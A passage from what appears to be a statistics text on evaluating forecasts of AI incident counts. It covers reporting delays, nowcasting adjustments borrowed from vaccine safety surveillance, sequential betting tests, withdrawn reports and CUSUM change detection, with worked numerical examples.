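Late reports make every forecast look too high, especially the highest. In the earlier nowcasting example, 80% of October's reports, 50% of November's and 10% of December's have arrived by the end of December. If the third quarter is complete and the higher forecast is right, the register will contain about 6.1 of the nine expected reports. If it contains six, comparing that count with the full forecasts of 9 and 4.5 gives a likelihood ratio of 0.7 for the higher forecast against the lower, which favours the lower forecast even though the higher one is right.

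Multiplying each month's forecast by the share of reports expected so far, as in nowcasting, lowers the forecasts to 6.12 and 3.06. The same six reports then give a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the higher forecast.

Vaccine researchers also adjust for incomplete data. In *Near real-time vaccine safety surveillance with partially accrued data*, Greene, Kulldorff and colleagues (2011) scaled expected counts by the share of the risk period that had passed and the share of hospital data that had arrived. Yih (2013) gives an example with 3.3 expected events, of which a quarter should appear in hospital records and the rest in emergency department records. Only 5% of the hospital records and 60% of the emergency department records had arrived, so the number of events expected in the available data was 3.3 × (0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.60), or about 1.5. Among the 31 monitoring systems that Leite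 (2018) reviewed, some adjusted for missing data and others delayed the analysis.

Evaluators of AI incident forecasts can follow the same rule. They should either score forecasts of provisional counts against those counts, or leave out every incident more recent than a stated lag, such as 90 days. Forecasters should submit the provisional forecasts themselves, because they may disagree about reporting delays as well as risk. Leaving out recent incidents is safer just after a new disclosure rule takes effect, when past delays are a poor guide to current ones.

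A running test must also count each report only once. The evaluator can do this by asking forecasters to predict how many entries the register will add each month for each earlier quarter. If incidents follow a Poisson process and their reporting delays are independent, these counts are independent, and the evaluator can add their log ratios as the counts arrive.

Waiting for outcomes also complicates the betting tests. When several questions are open at once, the evaluator has already bet on all of them and can't withdraw those bets after a good result. Henzi and Ziegel therefore stop the test only when the product would stay above 20 even if the evaluator lost every open bet. In their simulations, longer delays reduced the power of e-values more than that of an ordinary test.

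Withdrawn reports are more dangerous than late ones because they can undo a rejection the evaluator has already announced. In the invented example, 11 reports by the end of December give a ratio of 23. If the editors then merge two of those reports, the ratio falls to 11. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, simulated a sequential Poisson test with a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. The rate rose to 8.5% when one event later proved false, to 11.9% when two did, and to 17% when three did.

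The proposed solution is to choose a margin for false events beforehand and raise the thresholds accordingly. When the margin matched the actual number of false events, the false-alarm rate stayed between 4.7% and 5.2%. However, higher thresholds delay the signal. When the risk doubled and there were no false events, a margin of three raised the average number of events before a signal from 16 to 23. An evaluator can estimate the margin by counting the entries that disappeared between dated copies of the register.

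### Detecting a change in the rate

The tests so far ask whether a forecast has been wrong since monitoring began. If it was right for a long time and then failed, the early evidence in its favour hides the change. A cumulative-sum chart (CUSUM) avoids this by returning to zero whenever its total would become negative. To detect a doubling, the evaluator updates the total C in each period using the number of reports n and the forecast μ:

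new C = the larger of 0 and C + n × ln 2 − μ

In the invented year, a forecaster who expected a constant rate of 0.2 reports per billion sessions would forecast 0.8, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.7 reports for the four quarters. Suppose the quarters have one, one, four and five reports.

| Quarter | Forecast | Reports | Change in the total | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1 | −0.51 | 0 |
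| 3 | 1.8 | 4 | +0.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 5 | +0.77 | 1.74 |

A likelihood ratio calculated over the whole year would be 3.1, because the quiet first half is evidence against a doubling. The chart ends at 1.74, equivalent to a ratio of 5.7, the same result as if the evaluator had known to start in July.

Because the chart restarts so often, it will eventually give a false alarm, and its threshold controls only how often that happens. With a threshold of 3 and quarterly updates, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 20 quarters. Detecting a real doubling of the rate would still take about 16 expected reports at the new rate. A lower threshold would detect it sooner but cause more false alarms.

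An alarm means only that reports per session have probably increased. The chart can't show whether better reporting or greater danger caused the increase, so it helps to keep a second chart that covers only developers exempt from the disclosure rule or only severe incidents.
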